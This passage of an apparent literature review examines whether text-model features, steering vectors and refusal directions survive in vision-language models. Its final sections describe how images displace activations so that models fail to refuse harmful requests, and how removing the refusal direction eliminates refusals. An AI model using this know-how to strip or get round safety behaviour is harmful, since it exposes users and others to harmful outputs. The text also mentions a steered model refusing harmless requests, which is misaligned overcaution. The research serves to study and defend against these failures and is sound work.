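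| VLM | Features tested | Mean change on VSR | Largest change | Largest drop on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −15.5, for "above" | −0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −30.6, for "right side of" | −1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | −17.1 | −1.5 |

In PaliGemma 2, removing ten randomly chosen features from the same layers lowered VSR accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, and by 2 points at most. The spatial directions clearly matter to the model's answers, but the exact size of their effect is less certain. Batra and colleagues rank the features by the same drops they report, and the largest of many noisy measurements tend to be overestimates.

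For LLaVA-MORE, it isn't clear which control the teams ran, because two papers describe the same numbers differently. Naghashyar and colleagues attribute a column of small changes to removing random features. The later paper, by Batra and colleagues, reports the same numbers for all ten features but describes them as measuring how removing the spatial feature affects non-spatial statements.

The spatial features also seem to respond mostly to the question rather than the picture. In PaliGemma 2, replacing the picture with a plain grey image while keeping the question fixed reduced their mean activation by only 8.3%, compared with 36.8% for features for reading text in images. The spatial features did pass the test with neutral prompts, but a feature needed only slight activation on one of five prompts to pass, and the spatial prompts still asked about arrangement, layout and relative position.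 A feature that Gemma 2 already used for spatial language would probably have passed too.

Another comparison gives some evidence that PaliGemma 2 still relies heavily on directions inherited from Gemma 2 for general purposes. Batra and colleagues selected features with and without the requirement that they had rotated from their Gemma 2 directions. Removing the features selected without the requirement lowered PaliGemma 2's score on general questions by 24 to 26 points. With the requirement, the loss was close to zero. The features responsible for the larger loss must therefore have stayed fairly close to their Gemma 2 directions.

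In LLaVA-MORE, both teams traced the spatial features to attention heads with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching without running every replacement. They compared a normal run with one in which an average image vector replaced every image token. The effects were strongest in the middle layers, and two heads in the same layer recurred across several spatial relations. Neither team checked what these heads do in Llama 3.1, so it is unclear whether they had a similar role before multimodal training.

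### Whether multimodal training created the spatial features

Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 mostly acquired its middle-layer spatial features during multimodal fine-tuning. They base this on two released checkpoints, pt-448, which has completed PaliGemma 2's main training, and mix-448, which was tuned further on a mixture of tasks. Removing the same ten directions lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in pt-448 and 12.3 points in mix-448. For "right side of", the loss was 2.1 points in pt-448 and 30.6 in mix-448. Removing the directions for "behind" and "facing" slightly raised accuracy in pt-448 but lowered it in mix-448. For "ahead of", the loss was 10.3 points in both.

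Both checkpoints are already multimodal, so this comparison can't show what PaliGemma 2 inherited from Gemma 2. Any spatial feature in pt-448 might come from Gemma 2 or from PaliGemma 2's main training, and a feature missing from pt-448 might have existed in Gemma 2 and disappeared.

The difference could also have simpler explanations. Batra and colleagues identified the features by their large effects in mix-448, so the effects should be somewhat smaller in any other checkpoint. They also don't report how well pt-448 did on VSR before they removed anything. If its accuracy was already close to chance, perhaps because it had not learned to answer in the required form, it had little accuracy to lose. Testing Gemma 2 itself on written descriptions of scenes like those in Qin and colleagues' study would be more relevant to inheritance.

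It would also help to remove the original Gemma Scope direction from PaliGemma 2 and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing the adapted direction. Similar losses would mean that the text model's feature was good enough for this purpose, however much it had rotated. Neither paper includes this test.

### Steering, safety and reading text in images

Batra and colleagues also used the features to improve spatial accuracy. They took steering vectors from the instruction-tuned PaliGemma 2 and added them to the pretrained version. Their baseline was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the mean difference in activations between positive and negative examples at one layer. Their own method adds these mean differences at several layers, along with the decoder direction of a spatial feature at that feature's layer.

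| Steering method | Mean gain on VSR |
|---|---|
| One feature's decoder direction | 2.6 points |
| All ten features' decoder directions | 3.7 points |
| Mean shift at one layer | 9.0 points |
| Mean shifts at several layers | 10.8 points |
| Mean shifts at several layers, plus the decoder direction | 12.6 points |

Most of the gains come from the mean shifts, which are taken directly from the VLM's activations, so the gains depend little on having an SAE, whether old or new. For reading text in images, the full method gained 4.0 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the mean shift at one layer. One of the five features accounts for most of that difference. Without it, the other four gained only 0.3 points more than the baseline.

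Removing features worked better than adding them. Removing each of five text-reading features lowered accuracy on the matching part of OCRBench, a test of that skill, by 10 to 28 points and changed general accuracy by no more than 1.6 points.

Batra and colleagues tested safety with VLSBench, where a request becomes harmful only in combination with the picture. They looked for features that fired more often on harmful requests, removed them, and had another VLM judge whether the answers complied. Removing the top feature in each of six categories cut the success rate of harmful requests by between 18 and 28 points, with almost no loss on general questions. The average cut over all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points.

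They don't report removing random features as a comparison for this test, so it is hard to tell how much of the 9.7 points would have come from removing any features. Some removals made the model's output collapse instead of producing a refusal, and the researchers filtered these cases out afterwards. Their control with harmless requests checks for unsafe answers, so it wouldn't detect a model that had begun refusing too much.

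### SAEs trained on the VLM from scratch

Training a new SAE from scratch avoids bias towards the old dictionary. Rajaram and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images to train SAEs on five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that also uses Vicuna. People then looked at the text and images that activated a sample of features and judged whether the two matched. Text and image representations were mostly separate, but a larger share of features had the same meaning in both in deeper layers.

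They also tried to replace one object with another by steering the image tokens. Directions computed from pictures worked well. When they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. About 20 SAE features reproduced most of a direction's effect. Directions computed from the objects' names did no better than random ones, whether the directions came from the model's unembedding or from its activations on the written words.

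Layer depth may explain the failure. Deleting all the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions, so most of the necessary image information had already reached the text tokens by then. Features shared between images and text became common only in later layers. A text SAE could therefore fit image tokens best at depths where changing those tokens no longer affects the answer. Rajaram and colleagues didn't compare their features with an SAE from Vicuna, so the shared features could have come from Vicuna or formed during multimodal training.

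Batra and colleagues also trained SAEs from random weights on LLaVA-MORE, but got worse results. They ranked the features by odds ratio, and the top ten all came from one early layer and fired on every VSR example. Removing them changed accuracy by an average of +0.2 points, compared with −10.1 for the features from the warm-started SAEs. They take this as evidence that comparing the dictionaries is necessary. The ranking is a more likely cause than the SAEs, since it picked features that are always on, and the requirement that features have rotated can't be applied without an old dictionary. Rajaram and colleagues found useful features in SAEs trained from scratch.

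SAEs trained from scratch could provide a fairer test of preservation. A researcher could match each feature in a new VLM dictionary with the most similar feature in the text model's dictionary, regardless of its index. The benchmark would be the match between two text-model dictionaries trained from different random starting weights, since even those won't agree completely. Batra and colleagues compare their randomly initialized SAEs with the old ones only index by index, which will always give cosines near zero because the order of the features is arbitrary.

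### Changes when a VLM gets further training

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues compared LLaVA with a version fine-tuned further on captions about places, colours or sentiments. They ran both models on the same examples, which avoids the problem of different data. For a word such as "bus", they collected the residual-stream vectors from many captions and grouped them into 20 clusters, which they call concepts. They described each concept by the words that score highest when its average vector is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and matched it to the closest concept in the fine-tuned model.

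Some concepts kept most of their words and became more specialised, while others changed completely. After fine-tuning on places, for instance, concepts for "bus" appeared that included words such as "district" and "crossing". Longer training moved the concepts further from the originals.

Khayatan and colleagues then tested whether a simple shift could account for the changes. For the examples in concept k, let a_m be the vector from the original model and b_m the vector from the fine-tuned one. The shift is their average difference:

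Δ_k = mean(b_m − a_m)

Adding Δ_k to the original concept usually brought its words closer to those of the fine-tuned concept, but recovered only part of the change. Recovery was better when the concept's examples had all moved in a similar direction, with a correlation of 0.65 for the fine-tuning on colours, because a single correction can't update a concept whose examples moved in different directions.

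Both models in this comparison were already multimodal, so the result is evidence about how a VLM changes with more training rather than how a language model becomes one. The same calculation would work for Vicuna and LLaVA on text prompts, which both can process, and would show whether a text model's features need only a constant correction or must be relearned.

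## Steering the vision-language model with vectors from the text model

If multimodal training leaves a concept's direction roughly unchanged, a steering vector from the base language model should still work in the VLM. Gan and colleagues tested this by taking vectors from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and adding them to the 3-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma 2 and to Idefics3. They measured whether these VLMs got better at judging spatial relations and counting objects. Idefics3 is built on the instruct version of Llama 3.1, so it differs from the model its vectors came from in chat tuning as well as image training.

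### Making a vector from twenty sentences

For each concept, Gan and colleagues put together 20 short sentences. Each has an anchor word that expresses the concept, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". They ran the sentences through the text model and made three kinds of vector at each layer.

One vector is the mean shift between the anchor words and the other words. For the SAE vector, they used Gemma Scope or Llama Scope to find the features that activate most strongly on the anchor words. They then gave OpenAI's o3-mini each feature's label and five strongest examples, and dropped the features it classified as unrelated to the concept. This left fewer than 10 features per layer for each concept, and the SAE vector is the average of their decoder directions.

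The third vector comes from a linear probe, a classifier that separates anchor words from other words. Twenty sentences contain far fewer words than an activation has dimensions, so many classifiers would separate the two groups perfectly. To limit this, Gan and colleagues first reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, trained the classifier on the reduced activations, and mapped its direction back to the full space.

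The spatial vector is an average over words such as "on" and "under", so it doesn't represent any single relation and can't push the model towards "left" when the answer is "left". If it works as intended, it makes information about position in general more prominent.

They added each vector at image tokens, text tokens or both, but never at the tokens of the answer. To decide which layers to try, they blocked attention to the image tokens after each layer and measured how much accuracy fell. Based on the results, they tried layers 5 to 20 in the smaller PaliGemma 2 and in Idefics3, and layers 15 to 30 in the larger PaliGemma 2. With 16 layers and six strengths, each vector had 96 possible settings for each choice of tokens. They chose the setting that was most accurate on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, and tested it on 150 others.

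For spatial relations in the smaller PaliGemma 2, the best setting found in the search was layer 5 and strength 1.0. These were the lowest layer and highest strength covered, so a better setting may lie outside the range. Vectors of length 1 needed strengths of 10 to 60 in PaliGemma 2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much smaller.

### Changing the colour that the model names

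A simpler experiment used an image in a single shade of yellow-orange. Gan and colleagues used Gemma Scope to take a "red" direction from Gemma-2-9B and added it to the image tokens at layer 20 of the larger PaliGemma 2. As they raised the strength, the colour the model named changed from yellow to orange to red. In other examples, it changed from green to teal to blue, and from purple to pink to red.

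Gan and colleagues interpret this as the text concept blending with what the model has taken from the image. The intermediate colours support this interpretation, since a vector that only forced the word "red" into the answer would not obviously produce "orange" first. But the blending could also happen when the model chooses a word. If the vector raises the score of "red" while the image raises the score of "yellow", a related word such as "orange" might score highest. Steering half of the image and asking about each half separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

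Colour vectors taken from a VLM's own image tokens offer a useful comparison. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made such vectors for six colours from synthetic pictures of shapes, using Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To replace colour A with colour B, they changed every image token h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

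so the new colour is exactly as strong as the old one was and nobody has to choose α. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one. Vectors computed from average activations worked consistently better than directions from trained classifiers. Putting the text model's "red" into the same equation, on the same photographs, would show how much worse it is than the VLM's own "red". Neither group ran that test.

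### Results on CV-Bench and five other datasets

The largest gain on CV-Bench's spatial questions was 7.3 points, when applying the mean shift at both image and text tokens raised the smaller PaliGemma 2's accuracy from 76.0% to 83.3%. The largest gain on counting was 3.3 points. Gan and colleagues also tried steering with written instructions, such as to pay attention to where objects are, and chose the best of 30 for each concept. These prompts usually helped less than the vectors and sometimes lowered accuracy.

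They then applied the vectors to five other datasets, with the layer and strength fixed in advance. They used 25 or 50 questions from each dataset to choose whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both, and tested on the remaining questions. The two What'sUp datasets contain photographs of household objects in simple arrangements, and the BLINK questions ask which of two boxes fits an object better. CLEVR and the harder Super-CLEVR test counting. The table gives accuracy without steering and the change in points with each method.

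| Dataset | VLM | Unsteered | Prompt | SAE | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | PaliGemma 2 3B | 62.7 | −3.3 | +9.1 | +15.8 | +12.7 |
| | PaliGemma 2 10B | 68.5 | +2.5 | +11.6 | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| | Idefics3 | 62.2 | +1.3 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| What'sUp-B | PaliGemma 2 3B | 60.6 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| | PaliGemma 2 10B | 81.8 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| | Idefics3 | 52.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +5.0 | +11.5 |
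| BLINK | PaliGemma 2 3B | 41.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| | PaliGemma 2 10B | 51.6 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +6.2 |
| | Idefics3 | 53.6 | +1.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| CLEVR | PaliGemma 2 3B | 52.4 | +2.7 | +18.2 | +4.0 | +14.7 |
| | PaliGemma 2 10B | 70.7 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +0.9 | +9.8 |
| | Idefics3 | 59.8 | +5.3 | +28.2 | +24.7 | +34.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | PaliGemma 2 3B | 26.9 | +1.1 | +5.1 | +3.4 | +6.3 |
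| | PaliGemma 2 10B | 40.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| | Idefics3 | 66.5 | −2.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

On average, the mean shift added 7.6 points, the SAE vector 6.0, the probe 3.9 and the prompt 1.0. Four of the 45 results with vectors are losses, and four show no change. The smaller PaliGemma 2 got worse on What'sUp-B with every method, although the same vectors gave it large gains on What'sUp-A, which tests nearly the same skill.

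Idefics3's gain of 34.2 points on CLEVR is far larger than the other gains, and without it the mean shift's average gain falls below 6 points. Gan and colleagues suggest that the model could already count but wasn't using that ability on pictures. But Idefics3 started out less accurate on CLEVR than on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder, so something other than counting, such as the form of its answers, may have held its CLEVR score down. All three vectors raised the score by more than 24 points, so fairly unspecific steering might be enough to fix the problem.

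The vectors weren't entirely specific to their concepts either. In the smaller PaliGemma 2, a vector made from attribute words such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved accuracy on spatial questions. Gan and colleagues suggest that this vector helps the model identify the objects in question. It could equally be that adding any of several different vectors at the right layer improves the answers.

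### How much eleven answers can show

With 150 test questions, a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers. The standard error of a single accuracy near 76% is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 150) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. If the steered and unsteered models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.6 points. The gain would then be only 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

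The steered and unsteered models answered the same questions, so they can be compared with a paired test such as McNemar's. The test compares how many answers steering corrected with how many it spoiled. It ignores questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, because these carry no information about the difference. It treats each changed answer as a coin toss and computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. Many different splits give a net gain of 11, so the net gain alone doesn't determine the result.

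| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Standard error of the gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 2.1 points | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 3.3 points | 0.04 |
| 30 | 19 | 4.6 points | 0.15 |

Gan and colleagues report McNemar's test for What'sUp-A and CLEVR but not for CV-Bench. Their What'sUp-A results allow a rough guess at how many CV-Bench answers steering changed. For the mean shift in the smaller PaliGemma 2, the What'sUp-A confidence interval implies that steering changed about 17% of the answers. At the same rate, steering would have changed about 25 of the 150 CV-Bench answers, as in the middle row.

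Even that p-value of 0.04 overstates the evidence, because the 7.3-point gain is the best result among 54 combinations (three VLMs, two tasks, three kinds of vector and three choices of tokens). The evidence for the counting gain is weaker still, because the net gain is only five correct answers. Even if steering had turned no correct answers wrong, the p-value would be 0.06.

The evidence from the other datasets is much stronger. Across What'sUp-A and CLEVR, the mean shift and the SAE vector each gave a statistically significant gain in five of six tests, and the probe did in four. Vectors from the text model can clearly improve these VLMs' answers, whatever the reason.

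A small net change in score can hide many changes in both directions. The mean shift lowered Idefics3's score on What'sUp-A by one answer, but the p-value implies that about 69 of 358 answers changed, 34 from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in text models. Steering had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between examples, and many moved in the wrong direction. A study of transfer should therefore report corrected and newly wrong answers separately.

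### Whether any vector would have helped

Gan and colleagues compared their vectors with no steering and with prompting, but not with random vectors of the same length, which can also change a VLM's behaviour a good deal. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaVA-1.5 respond more safely to pictures with a harmful activity written on them. Their score for unsafe responses, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.276 without steering. A random direction lowered it to 0.183, and a mean vector from LLaVA-1.5 itself lowered it to 0.161. The random direction therefore produced about 80% of the mean vector's reduction, which without this control would have looked like an effect of the mean vector's meaning.

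The vector's direction did matter for how often the model recommended a human expert on legal, medical and financial questions. The mean vector raised the rate from 25.0% to 32.9%, while the random control direction lowered it to 22.4%.

Random vectors should get the same search over settings as the real vector, which otherwise has an unfair advantage. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) did this with a text-only Qwen2.5 model and mathematics problems in 12 languages. Steering with the vector for a problem's own language gave an average accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 62.43% for random vectors of the same length, chosen under the same procedure, and 62.10% for the vector of the most distant language. A similar test in PaliGemma 2 would search 96 settings for each of several random vectors and compare the results on the 150 held-out questions.

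### Comparing with the VLM's own vector

Even if the text model's vector beats random ones, it might still be a poor copy of the direction the VLM now uses, because a search over strengths can compensate for a direction that has rotated. Gan and colleagues' gains therefore show that the text model supplies a usable direction, but not that the direction is unchanged.

To measure how much training has changed it, a researcher can extract a second vector from the VLM with the same sentences and compute

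R = (A_text − A_0) / (A_own − A_0)

where A_0 is the accuracy without steering, A_text the accuracy with the text model's vector and A_own the accuracy with the VLM's own. An R of 1 means that the old vector works as well as a new one. Gan and colleagues leave vectors taken directly from the VLM to future work, so R is unknown for their models.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports this ratio for related text models, using vectors trained to improve mathematics. R was only 0.28 when vectors trained for the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B were applied to the base model. This figure may not apply to a single mean shift, because the vectors act at every layer and were transferred from descendant to parent. But it shows that a vector can lose most of its effect between two text models that differ only in chat tuning.

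If a vector from the text model fails to steer a VLM, that isn't evidence that the VLM lost the text model's steering vectors when the VLM's own vector fails too. For example, Parekh and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's own mean vector slightly lowered its accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture.

PaliGemma 2 inherited the vector's benefit only if the vector also helps Gemma 2. Gan and colleagues don't report testing whether it does. One way to test this would be to have Gemma 2 answer spatial questions about Qin and colleagues' written scene descriptions, with and without the vector.

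The best comparison of a parent's vectors with a VLM's own uses task vectors, which represent what a model should do with an input. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave either the parent or the VLM five written examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and saved the activation at the token just before the answer. They then gave the VLM a picture with no instructions and used activation patching, which replaced the activation at the matching token with the saved one instead of adding a vector to it. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks and the cosine similarity between the two models' task vectors.

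| VLM | Text model | No task vector | VLM's own vector | Text model's vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna | 0% | 32% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Idefics2 | Mistral | 1% | 51% | 52% | 0.89 |

R is therefore slightly above 1 for both VLMs. With 100 test queries per task, the 5-point advantage of Vicuna's vectors may be due to chance, but there is no sign that transferring the vectors reduced accuracy. The cosines make the vectors look more similar than they are, because vectors from mismatched tasks already had an average cosine of 0.58. The accuracies don't have this problem, since a vector for the wrong task would produce the wrong kind of answer.

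Luo and colleagues replaced the activation at a text token that follows the image. Their result is good evidence that Vicuna's and Mistral's representations of a task still work at that position, but it doesn't show whether a vector from the text model works on image tokens.

### From text to images inside one model

Other studies take vectors from text and apply them to images in the same multimodal model. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which uses one set of weights to generate both text and images token by token. For each concept, they built 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of pictures whose members differ only in that concept, such as a happy chef and a sad chef. They averaged the difference in activations across the sentence pairs to get one vector, and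 across the picture pairs to get another.

They added each vector to both kinds of output at a range of strengths, and an AI judge compared the results with unsteered outputs. Their recovery score is the success of the transferred vector divided by the success of the vector that came from the same kind of data as the output. The table gives averages over the three models and three ranges of layers.

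| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Scores above 1 mostly reflect a weak baseline. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the vectors from images steered images poorly, so text vectors could easily outperform them. UniAR gives a fairer comparison because its image vectors worked well. In its middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text.

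The failure of "left or right" is compatible with Gan and colleagues' gains on spatial questions because the two vectors do different things. Zeng and colleagues' vector has to move an object to one side, whereas Gan and colleagues' vector combines many spatial words and favours no side. "Left or right" also barely worked in most settings even when the modality stayed the same, so its low recovery is weak evidence about transfer.

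Some vectors had effects that didn't appear in their source data. A vector derived from formal and colloquial sentences made UniAR draw people in more formal clothes, and one derived from English and French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. Zeng and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Wang and Li found transfer only from text to images. That study mainly used BAGEL, which has separate weights for text and image output.

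When Gan and colleagues move a vector from Gemma 2 to PaliGemma 2's image tokens, both the weights and the kind of token change. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, only the kind of token changes. Their results make it more plausible that a direction from text can affect images, but can't show that the direction stays the same when a language model becomes a VLM. Zeng and colleagues also steered a model while it was generating images, whereas PaliGemma 2 only takes images as input.

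Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, stayed closer to Gan and colleagues' setting by steering how VLMs read photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral 3, they made one set of vectors for six emotions from stories and another from pictures. The story and picture vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but adding either one to the image tokens had a similar effect on which emotion the model named. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

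Geometry can explain how such different vectors have the same effect. If later layers respond only to one direction, two unit vectors that each have a component of 0.5 along it will have identical effects. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are orthogonal, the cosine between the full vectors is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A low cosine between a text model's vector and a VLM's own therefore doesn't show that the text model's vector has stopped working.

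Xing and colleagues also transferred vectors between VLMs from different families, where the cosines were near zero, by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations on ordinary photographs. The same technique could help transfer vectors from a base model to its VLM. If a map fitted on text prompts made Gemma 2's vectors work much better in PaliGemma 2, multimodal training probably rotated the directions rather than erasing them.

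Not every text vector works on image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues tried vectors for object names on image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, and they failed. Those vectors came from LLaVA-NeXT itself, so weight changes during multimodal training can't explain the failure. A vector from Vicuna might also fail on image tokens, even if multimodal training had left it intact.

### Honesty, persona and other behavioural vectors

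Vectors for honesty and personality might transfer differently from vectors for spatial relations, counts and colours, because they concern how a model responds rather than what a picture can show. Apart from work on refusal, no published study appears to have taken a vector for this kind of property from a text model's activations and tested it in the VLM built from that model.

*Personality Vector* (2025) tests a similar kind of transfer, but its vectors are differences between the weights of a language model fine-tuned for a personality trait and the original model's weights. Merging them into VLMs changed the answers to "How does this scene make you feel?" about the same picture, and ten people judged which answers were more favourable. A personality learned from text can therefore affect how a VLM talks about images. But a weight difference alters the computation throughout the network,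 so the result doesn't show that adding a single direction to the activations would have the same effect.

A suitable design already exists for text models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes vectors for traits such as "evil" from one training checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B and adds them to another. The effect is

Δ = τ_steered − τ_base

where τ is the trait score that an AI judge gives to the second checkpoint's responses, with and without the vector. For each trait, the layer and strength stay fixed across checkpoints. Replacing the two checkpoints with Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 would give a direct test of inheritance, first on text-only prompts and then on the same prompts with a picture. Keeping the strength fixed would show whether the vector has the same effect in both models, which a fresh search on the VLM can't do.

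## Whether refusal directions from the text model still work

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in text models refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. If a VLM answers a harmful request that its base language model would have refused, multimodal training may have destroyed that direction, or the direction may be intact but requests whose harm depends on a picture may not activate it. Correcting how the model represents images might be enough if the direction is intact, but the model would need new safety training if it is gone.

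### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens just before the answer. At each layer and position, they computed a vector r by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones. They then used a smaller validation set to choose the most effective of these vectors.

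Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along r from the activations eliminated most refusals of harmful requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. An image could interfere with either step. Some VLM studies define their directions by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, while others contrast refused with answered ones.

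### Whether refusal survives multimodal training

If the backbone is frozen, the refusal direction must still work on text-only prompts, because every activation equals the base model's. If the backbone is trained, the best available evidence is behavioural. For *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of things such as weapons, alcohol and gore, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They then asked models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided a toxic response, averaged over seven categories.

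| VLM | Base language model | Base model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

On captions, each VLM did almost as well as its base language model. Accounts of InstructBLIP generally describe its language model as frozen. If so, its small drop can't come from changed weights and probably reflects a different prompt format or version of Vicuna. The drops for the other two VLMs are about the same size, so they are weak evidence of any loss.

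The picture scores exaggerate the danger, because describing a photograph of a beer or a kitchen knife is harmless. But the models still treated the same content very differently in words and in pictures.

Some evidence suggests that multimodal training does not fully preserve refusal. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that safety declined during this training even when the training data was safe. Its weight analysis suggests that training may affect certain safety-related layers. Some training recipes may therefore weaken refusal itself as well as how reliably images trigger it.

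### How an image shifts the activations

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that models refuse far less often when a request is harmful only in light of an image than when its text is openly harmful. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposed a possible explanation, which is that adding any image moves the activations away from the region where the text model's safety training works.

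Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured this movement in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both built on Vicuna. They paired each request and picture with a text-only version in which a caption replaced the picture. At each layer, they computed

s = mean(h on safe text) − mean(h on unsafe text)

m = h(request with picture) − h(request with caption)

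The vector s points towards "safe", so it runs roughly opposite to Arditi and colleagues' r. The vector m is the shift the picture causes.

Linear classifiers trained on the text versions separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. On the picture versions, accuracy fell to about 60% because the classifiers labelled around 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. The average shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with s for harmful requests that the model answered, but below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank pictures shifted activations towards the safe side, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on what a picture shows.

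Displacement may not be the only problem, because classifiers trained directly on the picture versions reached only about 65% accuracy. This suggests that some information about harm never reaches the final token, where Zou and colleagues took their measurements.

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of m that lies along s:

h′ = h − [(m·s) / ‖s‖²] s

On one set of harmful requests with pictures, the correction lowered the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse from 70.5% to 43.6%, compared with 49.2% for text. For MiniGPT-4, the share fell from 72.4% to 44.6%, compared with 52.7% for text. On three sets of harmless requests, the correction raised the false alarm rate by at most 1.6 points.

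Taking the dot product of both sides of the equation with s gives h′·s = h(request with caption)·s, so the corrected activation has the same position along the safety direction as the captioned version. The model therefore gets its signal about harm from the caption, not from its own processing of the picture. The results are good evidence that later layers still respond to that signal, but weaker evidence that the picture alone could have supplied it.

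### Correcting the shift without a caption

A fixed correction avoids this problem because it contains no information about the particular request. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested one at three layers in each of five VLMs. They measured the average shift in activations caused by ordinary images and subtracted it, scaled to each prompt. Ordinary and harmful images shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every case.

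With a picture added, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of the test prompts that it always refused without one. Subtracting the correction vector at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. The correction raised refusals clearly more than the random vector did in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how one counts refusals. When Yin and colleagues looked for standard refusal phrases, the refusal rate rose by an average of 41 points. When an LLM judge also counted softer refusals and deflections, the rate was already 81% to 95% before any correction and rose by an average of only 8 points. Phrase matching may therefore exaggerate both how often the models originally failed to refuse and how much the correction helped.

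*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that refusal can be intact but not triggered. The study covered three models that also accept audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. Refusal directions computed separately for each kind of input were very similar, especially at the final layer, so images had not created a separate refusal direction. But the larger the shift an input caused, the more refused and answered requests overlapped along the shared direction.

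Guo and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from the average shift, leaving a vector g with

g·r = 0

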